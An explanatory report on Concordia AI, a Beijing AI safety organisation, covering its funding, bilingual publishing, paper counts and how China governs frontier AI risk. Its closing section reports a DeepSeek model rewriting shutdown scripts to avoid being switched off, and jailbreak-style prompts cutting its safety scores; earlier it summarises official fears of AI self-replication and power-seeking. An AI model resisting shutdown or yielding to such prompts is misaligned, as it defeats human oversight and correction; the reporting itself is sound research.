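# Concordia AI's publishing in Chinese and English on AI safety and governance

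## Concordia AI and the readers it writes for

Concordia AI (安远AI) is a social enterprise in Beijing that works on the safety and governance of artificial intelligence. It focuses mainly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the harm such models could do through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Since October 2023 it has published a recurring survey, *State of AI Safety in China*, along with a newsletter, risk evaluations of AI models and other work, in English, Chinese or both. It also advises Chinese AI companies, helps draft Chinese standards and brings Chinese and foreign researchers together at conferences. Being active in the field it reports on gives it good access, but is also a reason for readers to ask who pays for its writing and whom it is for.

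### People, legal form and money

Brian Tse founded Concordia AI and is its chief executive. He described its origins in Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a 2025 podcast interview. He came to AI at Tsinghua University in Beijing about ten years earlier, then went to Britain as a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began at Oxford. Around 2019 he advised OpenAI on how to release early language models such as GPT-2. Back in Beijing, he helped the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research institute, write a set of ethics principles, and he dates Concordia's founding to about that time. He had earlier been an investment banker at J.P. Morgan, according to a conference biography, SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025).

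Kwan Yee Ng, who oversees Concordia AI's international work, is the other person foreign readers are likely to encounter. She was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and then worked with the international relations scholar Wang Jisi at Peking University, according to Bush China Foundation's *Kwan Yee Ng*. She also joined the writing team of the international scientific report on AI safety chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists her as a contributor.

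Concordia AI has an office in Beijing and a growing presence in Singapore. It published its first survey under an older name, Concordia Consulting. The second, *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024), describes the organisation but gives no headcount. Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad sign most of the 2026 briefs in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

The 2024 survey is the fullest source on Concordia AI's legal form and funding. Zhou and colleagues call the organization "a certified social enterprise", meaning a business with a social purpose, and the only one in its field in China. They do not say who certified it. They write that no government or political group funds it, but that it has received consulting fees from "various companies in mainland China, Hong Kong, and Singapore". They state that no payment was connected to the making of the survey, but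 do not say whether foundations or private donors contribute. Because they give no sums and name none of the companies, readers cannot tell how much Concordia AI was paid or whether a particular company discussed in the survey was a client.

Selling advice is perhaps less unusual for a safety group in Beijing than for one in London or San Francisco. Elias Mercer explains in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) that foreign nonprofits must register an office in China or go through a Chinese partner and its bank account to fund activity there. Mercer also cites Nick Corvino, who wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" and that commercial providers depend on finding customers. Neither discusses Concordia AI's own accounts.

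Tse groups the work under three pillars, but by type of activity there are four:

- **Research** covers the surveys, the newsletter and a platform that scores frontier models for risk.
- **Convening** began on a large scale in June 2023 with a full-day forum at BAAI's annual conference, where people from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind spoke alongside professors from Tsinghua and Peking University. The current equivalent is a safety forum at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, China's main annual AI conference.
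- **Consulting** means helping AI developers to write and apply safety frameworks.
- **Policy advice** includes work on national standards committees, consultations for government bodies and a post as deputy chief expert on a safety committee of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which four central government departments oversee.

The last two put Concordia AI close to drafts and discussions that few foreign analysts could follow. They also give it clients and colleagues it has reasons not to offend. Zhou and colleagues wrote of their "unique position" to understand the field and, on the same page, disclosed the fees as a potential conflict of interest.

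### Two aims

One aim is to inform foreign readers about China. In its October 2023 survey, Concordia AI wrote that international understanding of China's thoughts and actions on AI safety "remains limited", and that it meant "to close that knowledge gap". In May 2024, on the Carnegie Council podcast *The State of AI Safety in China*, Ng said that after the launch of ChatGPT "some influential voices" had framed AI as a zero-sum competition between China and some Western countries, and had argued that China did not care about the risks or was unlikely to act on them. So Concordia AI had a claim to test in its English publications, as well as information to provide. This is slightly awkward for a survey, because evidence of Chinese concern also supports the writer's case.

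Small details in the newsletter point to the same intended reader. The first issue, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* (2023), has footnotes explaining what China's National Development and Reform Commission and its Ministry of Science and Technology do, which few readers in Beijing would need to be told.

Concordia AI has an interest in this gap existing, so outside testimony counts for more. The host of Cognitive Revolution had recently attended a conference in Berkeley when he interviewed Tse. He reported that many of the policy discussions there, including some with technical staff at frontier developers, explicitly assumed things like "China doesn't care about AI safety". He also admitted that he had never been to China. In the autumn of 2026, a Concordia delegation toured the United States and visited OpenAI's headquarters. Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay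 Area to Discuss Risks*, relayed Ng's account that American researchers had wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the US did, and how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks. The second question is close to the one the first survey was meant to answer three years earlier. The American researchers may not have heard the answer, or they may have thought it had changed or wanted to hear it in person.

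The other aim is to bring international safety research and practice to Chinese researchers, companies and officials. Concordia AI's own statements of this aim are less explicit, and the three cited here don't mention foreign research. In its first newsletter, Concordia AI promises to "support AI safety communities in China". The 2024 survey uses the phrase "technical AI safety field-building in China" and gives examples that include a fellowship on safety and alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). Tse told the podcast that his staff help leading labs develop safety frameworks and adopt best practices.

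The foreign element is easier to see in the organisation's activities. It ran a lecture series on alignment in China with speakers such as Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and Max Tegmark, and translated alignment writing from English into Chinese to publicise it. Tse wrote the Chinese version of OpenAI's charter and has advised AI authors on publishing in China, according to GovAI's *Brian Tse*. His stated reason for starting Concordia, "bridging these different worlds", is general enough to cover both directions. Still, a foreigner can read the case for the first aim at length in English, but has to piece together the second from biographies and lists of events.

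### Why the language matters

Many Chinese AI researchers read and publish in English, but few policy readers outside the Chinese-speaking world read Chinese. Translation into English therefore serves a different purpose from translation into Chinese.

Translation gives English readers access to Chinese writing on AI. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates such writing, started his *ChinAI Newsletter* on the assumption that the people who know most about many AI questions are Chinese and share what they know in Chinese. Concordia AI acted on a similar assumption in 2023 with a website of translated essays and speeches by Chinese experts. It also led the English translation of a scholars' draft of a Chinese AI law for DigiChina, a Stanford project. But readers who depend on a translator cannot check the wording or know which speeches the translator left out. For several documents,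 the newsletter links to the Chinese original beside the English version, so readers who can find a Chinese speaker can have the wording checked.

Translation into Chinese does less to widen access, at least for specialists. A Tsinghua professor who works on alignment does not need a Chinese edition of an English paper. Translation is more likely to help officials, company managers, students and people who draft standards, because it settles the Chinese terms and gives them sentences they can quote or amend. It also lets the Chinese public read the writer's judgements. In 2026, the host of Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* remarked that Concordia AI publishes its risk monitor in both languages "without apparent difficulty", although Chinese models do worse on it than those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

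A job advertisement hints that Concordia AI's international team works mainly from Chinese into English. The listing for a *Research Manager/Researcher, International AI Governance* in Singapore requires professional Mandarin for reading and listening and experience writing policy analysis in English, but doesn't list written Chinese as a requirement.

### One word for safety and security

Chinese has a single word, *anquan* (安全), where English has "safety" and "security". In their 2024 survey, Zhou and colleagues define AI safety as protection against broadly harmful consequences of AI systems, such as accidents and misuse, and AI security as protection of the systems themselves from attack and compromise. The Chinese term 人工智能安全 ("AI *anquan*") covers both. Their survey is limited to safety, leaving out subjects such as the protection of model weights and data, and uses "AI safety/security"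 wherever the Chinese is ambiguous. In *ChinAI #343*, Ding uses the same slash for the title of a Chinese think tank's report.

Writing "safety/security" does not fully convey *anquan*, because in official use the word can also mean the security of the political order. One Chinese standard requires developers of generative AI to guard against 31 主要安全风险, literally "main *anquan* risks", and to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions for the purpose. The list begins with violations of "core socialist values", which include undermining national unity and social stability. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) translates the Chinese phrase as "Main Safety and Security Risks", using two English words for *anquan*. To English readers who follow this field, "safety" suggests engineered pathogens or runaway systems and "security" suggests hackers, but neither suggests censorship.

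This affects how much readers can infer from a Chinese statement. In her 2024 talk *AI Policy in China*, Ng discussed a resolution from that July's "third plenum", a meeting of the Communist Party leadership. The resolution proposed oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI, and Ng called it one of the strongest public signals that people at the top of the Chinese system were concerned about AI safety. She also cited the official study materials, which placed AI beside biological security and natural disasters and advised prevention. These details favour her reading, but cybersecurity was in the same group, and an English reader could not tell from the resolution alone which kind of *anquan* the leadership had most in mind.

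### Four Chinese institutions

Four Chinese organizations appear repeatedly in Concordia AI's publications. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) is an official standards committee that publishes guidance for developers on assessing their own models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that also runs safety tests. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute that builds models and studies their safety. It co-wrote a risk management framework with Concordia AI. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries.

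These bodies overlap. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a standards working group on AI safety that began meeting in March 2026, and that one of the vice-chairs comes from CAICT. The laboratory and CAICT also both belong to CnAISDA. Agreement among these bodies is therefore weaker evidence of a broad Chinese consensus than agreement among four separate bodies would be.

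Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China in international discussions. Foreigners easily mistake it for a regulator or a testing agency, but Singer and colleagues found few signs that it tested models itself, though some of its members do. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, translates literally as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development before safety, the reverse of the English name. The difference may be only stylistic, but the Chinese order is closer to what Singer and colleagues concluded about the government's priorities. They concluded that its immediate concern was economic growth through AI, and that it probably backed the association mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions.

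## What has been published, and in which language

Concordia AI writes most of its work about China in English, including the newsletter and every known edition of the *State of AI Safety in China* survey. Its writing for Chinese readers is harder to list, partly because some of it appears in other institutions' books. For instance, it announced in the newsletter issue *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) that it had written a section on bioethics and biosecurity for a Chinese-language volume on AI in science from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The risk monitoring platform and the risk management framework written with Shanghai AI Laboratory cover AI models from any country.

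| Publication | Date | Main intended reader | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Safety in China*, first edition | October 2023 | Foreign policy readers and researchers | English |
| Second edition | May 2024 | The same | English; a Chinese site lists it under a Chinese title |
| Third edition | 2025 | The same | English; Chinese edition unconfirmed |
| Fourth edition, with companion website | July 2026 | The same | English; Chinese edition unconfirmed |
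| *AI Safety in China* newsletter | Since 2023 | The same | English |
| Essays and speeches by Chinese experts | Since 2023 | The same | English translations of Chinese texts |
| "Responsible Open-Sourcing of Foundation Models" | By May 2024 | Probably Chinese developers and officials | Unconfirmed |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | 2025 | AI developers | English; full Chinese text unconfirmed |
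| Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform | 2025; version 2.0 in July 2026 | Developers, officials and researchers in China and abroad | Chinese and English |
| Section in the Academy of Sciences volume | Announced spring 2026 | Chinese scientists | Chinese |

"Unconfirmed" means that no such text has come to light. Concordia AI may still have written one.

The document site 发现报告 (Fxbaogao) lists Zhou, Ng and Tse's *State of AI Safety in China* (2024) under the Chinese title 中国人工智能安全全景报告, roughly "Panoramic report on AI safety in China", but the text is in English. Someone searching in Chinese could easily mistake it for a Chinese edition. The evidence that the monitoring platform publishes in both languages is better but second-hand. It comes from a remark by the host of Cognitive Revolution, which leaves open whether every report on the platform exists in full in both. Zhou and colleagues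 list the open-sourcing report next to Concordia AI's post on a Chinese industry committee, which suggests a Chinese readership, but they give only an English title.

Concordia AI also misses some corrections by publishing the surveys only in English, because the Chinese officials and company managers best placed to spot mistakes about their own work are less likely to read them.

### From a long report to a website

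The first edition was about 160 pages long and covered domestic governance, international governance, technical research, expert views, company practice and public opinion. Concordia knew of no earlier attempt to map the whole field. Much of the report described capacity that China had not yet applied to frontier risks. For example, the government already had a registry of algorithms and safety reviews for some AI services, and the report argued that it could adapt them. The report described Chinese developers as largely passive, with published tests that mostly covered truthfulness and toxic content.

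Seven months later, Zhou and colleagues covered the same six subjects in a slide deck. Each slide's title states a finding in a full sentence, with a few bullet points under it. Technical research now comes first and takes up about a quarter of the deck. Slides are easier to brief from than a long report, but they leave little room for argument, and several findings have two or three lines of support.

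In early 2025 Concordia AI published a shorter web review of the previous year. It dropped public opinion, the subject with the weakest evidence. For the 2024 edition Zhou and colleagues had found only one new poll, by the state-backed outlet The Paper, and more than two-thirds of its respondents were under 35. The review also added a forecast to each of the five remaining subjects, so readers could later check the writers' judgement. Concordia AI published a third full edition later in 2025 and a fourth, with an interactive companion website, on 14 July 2026.

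Most of the source material is public. Staff collect it in running databases of policy documents, technical papers and unofficial dialogues, and by early 2025 they also had a database of more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations. They sort domestic policy measures by how binding they are, from "harder measures like binding regulations to softer measures like voluntary standards", as Ng put it. This matters in China because a standards committee, a ministry and a university law school may all publish documents that look like rules. Outside reviewers commented on the 2024 deck, including on how it counts papers.

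The method is weaker for expert opinion. For the review of 2024, Concordia AI chose sources for their prominence and influence on policy: major conferences, international dialogues, state media and the publications of the think tank CAICT. It then focused on experts who had expressed concern about frontier risks, a choice it disclosed and attributed to limits of data and space. The review therefore shows which prominent people are worried and what they propose, but not how common the worry is.

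The same review contains one attempt to measure attention. Staff counted forums at government-sponsored conferences whose titles included words such as "safety", "governance", "law" or "ethics". At WAIC, the count rose from 10 of 133 forums in 2023 (about 8%) to 15 of 107 in 2024 (14%). At the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing, they found none in either year. Words like "law" and "ethics" cover much that is unrelated to catastrophic risk, and one of the 15 WAIC forums was Concordia AI's own.

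Public documents are least useful on company practice. Zhou and colleagues called internal ethics work at Chinese companies "largely a black box". They reported a claim by the financial technology company Ant Group that nearly 20% of its large-model technical staff worked on ethics, but warned that the figure was difficult to verify. They thought the company's leading role in writing an international standard for security tests partly supported it. By the review of 2024, Concordia AI had turned to public commitments, industry associations and the views of company leaders, because companies disclosed so little about their internal work.

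### Counting the safety papers

Concordia AI also counts Chinese papers on frontier AI safety. Zhou and colleagues set out the criteria for inclusion in 2024. They included papers and preprints (papers posted online before peer review) to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. The research had to concern frontier models, which mostly meant large models or AI models for science. They left out safety research on smaller models to keep the dataset clearly defined, and acknowledged that this excluded many relevant papers.

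They then sorted the papers by topic. Alignment was the largest topic. The others were robustness (whether a model withstands attacks and unusual inputs), "systemic safety" (wider dangers such as cyberattacks and deepfakes) and monitoring, which includes interpretability (trying to explain what happens inside a model) and tests for dangerous abilities. Very few papers were on interpretability, partly, they noted, because researchers often do this work on smaller models, which the rule excludes.

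| Period | Papers a month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 | Zhou and colleagues |
| About six months to May 2024 | Nearly 15 | Zhou and colleagues |
| 2024 | 18 | Concordia AI's review of 2024 |
| June 2025 | About 36 | EconoTimes, from the 2026 edition |
| April 2026 | 57 | EconoTimes, from the 2026 edition |

The number of papers per month rose almost fourfold in a little over two years, from nearly 15 to 57, which is equivalent to doubling every 13 or 14 months. It rose 58% in the ten months from June 2025 to April 2026. These growth rates are rough because the early figures are averages and the last two are single months. Papers bunch around conference deadlines, so one busy month can exaggerate a trend. In early 2025 Concordia AI suggested that interest might have levelled off, since the rate had stayed steady through 2024, but by June the rate had doubled.

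The last two figures come from EconoTimes, where Elias Mercer attributes them to Concordia AI's July 2026 report. The first, 36 papers in June, fits well with Concordia AI's earlier totals. The database would have held roughly 270 papers by mid-December 2024, at about seven a month from April 2023 and 18 a month in 2024. In *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, Concordia AI put the total at over 700 by November 2025. That leaves at least 430 papers for eleven and a half months, or about 37 a month. These totals don't cover April 2026, so the figure of 57 depends on Mercer's article alone.

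Some of the growth probably reflects the spread of large models rather than new interest in safety. A researcher who spent years attacking image classifiers and now attacks chatbots enters the count without having become any more concerned about catastrophe. The count also leaves out the total amount of Chinese research on large models. If that total grew fourfold over the same period, the share devoted to safety did not change. The count does not compare China with other countries, and the definition of a "Chinese" group is loose. In 2024, one of the key groups was a ByteDance team whose safety researchers worked in the United States.

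Zhou and colleagues used a proxy for research quality. They checked whether each paper's last two or three authors, who usually direct the research, had received best-paper honours at leading conferences or appeared on a Stanford list of highly cited scientists. At 8 of the 11 groups they identified as key, at least one of these authors had. They acknowledged that these measures are incomplete and lag behind current work. The measures also reflect senior researchers' earlier work, often on other subjects, so they are weak evidence of the safety papers' quality.

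The number of key groups is also hard to compare between editions. It fell from 13 in the 2023 edition to 11 in the next because Zhou and colleagues had raised the threshold to three frontier safety papers by the same senior author. It then rose to 24 by December 2024. Concordia AI suggested that more researchers might be making safety their main focus, but the database had also grown from 13 months of papers to 20. If the three papers could fall anywhere in that period, some groups would have qualified only because the period was longer. For 2026, EconoTimes reports 28 groups, 20 of them at universities, and says Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote roughly one paper in ten.

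### A newsletter item from start to finish

The newsletter covers shorter periods than the surveys, and its schedule has varied. It was fortnightly in 2024. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) came late and covered January to March, because staff had been busy with the Paris AI summit and other research. Concordia AI published four issues in September and October 2026.

In issue 26, from spring 2026, Concordia AI divided most policy items into "Background", "Content" and "Implications". One item is about the AI safety working group at TC260, the standards committee. As background, Concordia AI explains that TC260 announced the group on 20 March, and that a special group on emerging technologies had previously handled AI safety along with subjects such as quantum computing. Foreign readers need the second fact to see that AI safety had become a higher priority for the committee.

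The "Content" section lists the chair and four vice-chairs, with their names in Chinese characters and their employers, which include the national cybersecurity emergency team and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. It also covers the first meeting, on 31 March, and six priorities for new standards that TC260 published on 4 April. The writers give their own opinion separately, under "Implications", where they say the new group shows that AI safety is becoming a higher priority within TC260 and could speed up national standards. They suggest watching whether and when the group updates its January 2025 plan of the standards it means to draft, which gives readers a way to check that interpretation later.

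Soon afterwards Concordia AI joined the working group, which it announced near the end of *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The same issue covers a 90-page TC260 report on AI agents, but the item on that report does not mention the membership, though readers would have found it most useful there.

The surveys, like the newsletter, pair links to versions of a text in different languages. Zhou and colleagues linked to the English and Chinese versions of the Chinese government's 2024 work report, marked "En" and "Ch", and to the Chinese and French texts of a Franco-Chinese statement on AI. Printing the Chinese title beside the English also helps readers check a translation. In issue 26, the writers translate 安全养殖手册, the title of a guidance document from the Ministry of State Security, as "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", though the characters mean only "safe farming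 manual". "Lobster" is a Chinese nickname for OpenClaw, the AI agent program that the document warns about, and the translators added it to preserve the joke.

They are less careful with *anquan*, which means both safety and security. The six TC260 priorities appear in English only, four with "security" and two with "safety". Chinese standards normally use *anquan* for both, so the difference probably comes from the translator. An English reader could easily conclude that TC260 treats "agent safety" as a different kind of problem from "AI application security". Zhou and colleagues' rule of writing "safety/security" in doubtful cases would have prevented this, but made the text somewhat harder to read.

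### "Bottom-line thinking"

Some Chinese terms have no settled English equivalent. In the 2023 survey, Concordia AI reported that several leading experts had applied "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维) to AI. It translated the phrase literally, printed the Chinese beside it, and added that the idea "bears similarities to the precautionary principle in EU policymaking".

Without the explanation, the literal translation of 底线思维, "bottom-line thinking", would mislead English readers, who know a bottom line as a profit figure or the conclusion of an argument. In Chinese official language, the phrase means preparing for the worst outcome and deciding in advance what must not happen. Concordia AI's comparison with the European precautionary principle gets the reader much closer, and it is fair because Concordia AI claimed only a similarity. However, the precautionary principle is part of EU law and can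 justify restricting a product before the science is settled. Bottom-line thinking is a habit of mind that leaders urge on officials, who can follow it by drawing up an emergency plan without slowing development. A European reader might therefore expect more regulation from the phrase than a Chinese speaker would.

In its review of 2024, Concordia AI wrote that ministers at WAIC had discussed "AI safety bottom lines", without giving the Chinese term or explaining the phrase. Someone who had read the 2023 survey would understand it as limits that AI must not cross, but other readers might think the ministers had reached conclusions.

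### The framework and the risk monitor

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework advises companies that build advanced models on how to identify a risk, set thresholds, test a model against them, reduce the risk and decide who is responsible for it. Its existence is not evidence that any Chinese company follows this advice.

Concordia AI uses its monitoring platform to test models itself. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the platform began by testing models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Developers already publish tests of their own models, but they don't use a common standard and the results aren't independently verified. Outside evaluations are usually one-off. Concordia AI therefore tests many developers' models for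 the same risks and reports the results quarterly.

Repeated tests show a trend only if the scale stays the same. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter but that there had been no progress on loss of control. It launched version 2.0 of the platform at WAIC on 19 July, and its headline in August was that risk indices had risen "severalfold". Because the version changed between the two reports, a reader would need to find out how much of that rise came from more dangerous models and how much from changes to the tests before comparing them.

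## How well the reports describe China

In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, an August 2025 opinion article for Time magazine, Concordia AI's founder Brian Tse argued that people in US policy and technology circles excuse a reckless race by wrongly saying that China doesn't care about safety. He wrote that for Chinese leaders, "safety isn't a constraint; it's a prerequisite".

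Tse gave specific evidence. In April 2025 Xi Jinping had chaired a study session on AI for the Politburo, a top leadership body of the Communist Party, and warned of "unprecedented" risks. China's national emergency plan listed AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. Regulators required safety assessments of generative AI before release and had recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market. China had issued more national AI standards in six months than in the previous three years, and its output of papers on frontier AI safety had more than doubled in a year. He cited Chinese government pages for much of this, and Concordia AI's own 2025 survey for the claim about standards.

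All of this evidence is about leaders, regulators and researchers, and it doesn't show what AI companies do when no rule compels them. Some of it would also be true of a government that worried mainly about political speech.

Concordia AI's surveys are more cautious than the opinion article in Time. In 2023 Concordia AI found that the government had not yet applied its existing rules to frontier risks, and that companies were largely passive. In 2024 Zhou and colleagues added that local policies on large models in China's three biggest AI hubs aimed mainly to speed up development, though they also had provisions on ethics and testing. An opinion article has to be shorter and bolder than a survey, but the opening paragraphs in Time include none of these qualifications.

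### Government planning for loss of control

Tse's claims about what officials plan for have the strongest independent support. The main document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which experts drafted under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, traces the framework's development. In the first version, from September 2024, the drafters said they could not rule out that future AI would obtain resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. A year later they added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human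 survival, and most AI safety researchers in Berkeley would be familiar with all of these concerns.

Sheehan and Singer (2025), two analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, examine the 2025 version more closely in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. They describe how the drafters paired risks with technical countermeasures. The drafters say developers should keep sensitive nuclear, biological and chemical data out of training to prevent weapons misuse, and build in circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations to guard against loss of control.

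Sheehan and Singer concluded that the document was mainly for a domestic audience, which favours Tse's reading. A document written to impress foreigners would be poor evidence of what officials worry about. There were some signs of a foreign audience, since the document came with an official English translation and its drafters tied the first version to China's diplomacy on AI. But the regulator released it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations the week after, and the first version had led to a draft plan for Chinese technical standards within four months.

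Sheehan and Singer also limited the claim. The framework is not binding, and they found its one countermeasure for the risks of open models unsatisfying. Control of political content had driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they expected that to continue. Overall, they judged that China gave development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". This is hard to reconcile with safety as a prerequisite, unless the prerequisite is fairly undemanding. Singer convenes unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts, so the two are not complete outsiders. Their view is still useful because they read the Chinese documents themselves rather than relying on Concordia AI's summaries.

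Official documents and statements since Tse's article have added support for his claim about the leadership. In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents, which act with less supervision than chatbots. Developers must improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In July Xi told the World AI Conference that AI should "always remain under human control". A third version of the framework followed in September, with a warning that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend", according to Catherine Thorbecke's column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). But Beijing has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside assessments, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

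How much these plans matter inside the government is harder to judge. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, a newsletter article for the American policy group SCSP, Lee (2026) thinks Chinese officials mostly debate control versus speed, whereas Americans debate safety versus speed. Her best evidence is a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen set out six categories of AI risk, beginning with political security, which included the danger that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could set off unrest. His remedies included stronger Party leadership and better monitoring, but not slower development. Lee accepts that China has a community concerned with frontier risks, including Shanghai AI Laboratory and a number of academics, but thinks it has far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies.

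If she is right, Concordia AI's surveys have a bias that careful sourcing would not remove. A survey of AI safety in China is mostly about the people who work on it there. Concordia AI knows these people well and works with some of them. Readers can learn what this community thinks and still overestimate how often its views prevail.

### What the safety assessments test

Tse's weakest evidence is the mandatory assessment before release. The standard that developers must meet puts political content first. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, found that one set of sample test questions treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and bad international opinion of China as a possible risk to national security. The group also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from DeepSeek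 and Zhipu named none, and described the government's efforts to protect the culture of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's model named some, along with government-sponsored initiatives.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms signed an AI safety pledge, promising to guard against catastrophe. Some Western analysts took this as a sign of agreement between the two countries. China Media Project found that ten of the 17 had also contributed to the standard with the political tests.

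This does not contradict Concordia AI's surveys. The group was answering Western writers such as Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had written that China cares about the same safety risks "as us", and Concordia AI's 2023 survey had itself shown that companies' published tests were narrow. But this does undercut the paragraph in Time where Tse cites the assessments and the 3,500 removed products as signs that safety is a political priority. The paragraph doesn't say what the assessments test or which rules the products broke, so an American reader will probably imagine tests for bioweapons.

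Tse could fairly answer that a state that can make every developer test for one thing can later make them test for another. Concordia AI made much the same argument in 2023. Test results from the think tank CAICT suggest that this shift is far from complete. According to ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, CAICT tested AI agents in the second quarter of 2026 and found that their content was mostly under control but that rates of harmful behaviour were high in other areas. This is roughly what one would expect if developers had put most of their effort into the rules that can get a product banned.

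### What companies disclose

On company practice, the best outside figures come from SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. It reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, among them Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main results:

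| Safety disclosure | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A published result that matches a specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

These figures count only published tests, and companies may test without publishing. Lee cites a report that DeepSeek runs internal tests for frontier risks but does not publish the results. The total also goes back to 2021, when few developers anywhere published such tests, and probably includes many minor variants of the same model. Without an equivalent count for American developers, the 3.6% does not show how far behind Chinese companies are.

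Even so, readers of Concordia AI's surveys should have expected SemiAnalysis's count, which measures the passivity and secrecy that the 2023 and 2024 editions had described. The count conflicts with the title of Tse's article if "China" includes the companies that build the models. Foreigners who doubt official speeches tend to look at how those companies behave. The LessWrong post *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that China's appeals for cooperation would be more credible if its companies adopted global best practice at home.

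Company behaviour may now be changing. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) lists several steps companies took in the weeks before December. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with outside evaluations of frontier risks, which Thorbecke says no major Chinese AI company had done before. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its latest model. Zhipu reviewed the security of its new model before a staged release of the weights, the trained parameters that anyone can then download and run. A few weeks of good examples don't erase the largest firms' earlier record, but they suggest that "largely passive" is becoming an outdated description of them.

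### How common the worry is

Many people in China do not share the fears that Concordia AI documents. In a New York Times article that The Straits Times reprinted as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo imagined that Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by shutting it off, blacking out the internet and rounding up whoever was responsible. Another New York Times report, which Business Report summarised in *The US and China diverge on how best to manage AI's growing risks*, described a general view in China that AI is manageable and its benefits outweigh its risks.

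Some of the scepticism is about who is giving the warning. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering", as Lee recounts, and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a widely read blog post, translated in Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu was worried about AI himself. He expected it to program as well as he could within a year and described the race as self-destructive, but he wanted the technology to be open and cheap, and not controlled by a few American firms.

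Concordia AI's review of 2024 concentrated on experts who were already worried about AI, and New York Times reporting suggests that they are not typical. Concordia AI's work therefore shows little of what less worried people in China think, although it doesn't rule out that such views are common.

Tse and Kuo could also both be right. Tse quotes Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who said at Davos that you cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes are under control. Ding was assuming that good brakes are available, and so is an official who would simply pull the plug. Such officials can take safety very seriously and still see no reason to slow down. Many of the Americans Tse wants to persuade fear that nobody knows how to build the brakes, so they mean something more by "taking safety seriously".

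### DeepSeek as a client

Concordia AI now also publishes findings about a company that pays it. In November 2026 it released *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an evaluation that DeepSeek had commissioned. According to Concordia AI, the two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results. Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. The summary of these terms omits the size of the fee and who decided to make the report public.

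The overall verdict is reassuring. In all five areas tested (cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control), the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the strongest open and closed models in the comparison, and it was substantially safer than its predecessor. Several results are unfavourable:

- Without added guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases to avoid being switched off. With them, it did so in 12%.
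- When attackers adapted their prompts to get around its safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100.
- It had become more reluctant to persuade people on harmful topics, but was still clearly worse at this than the other models.

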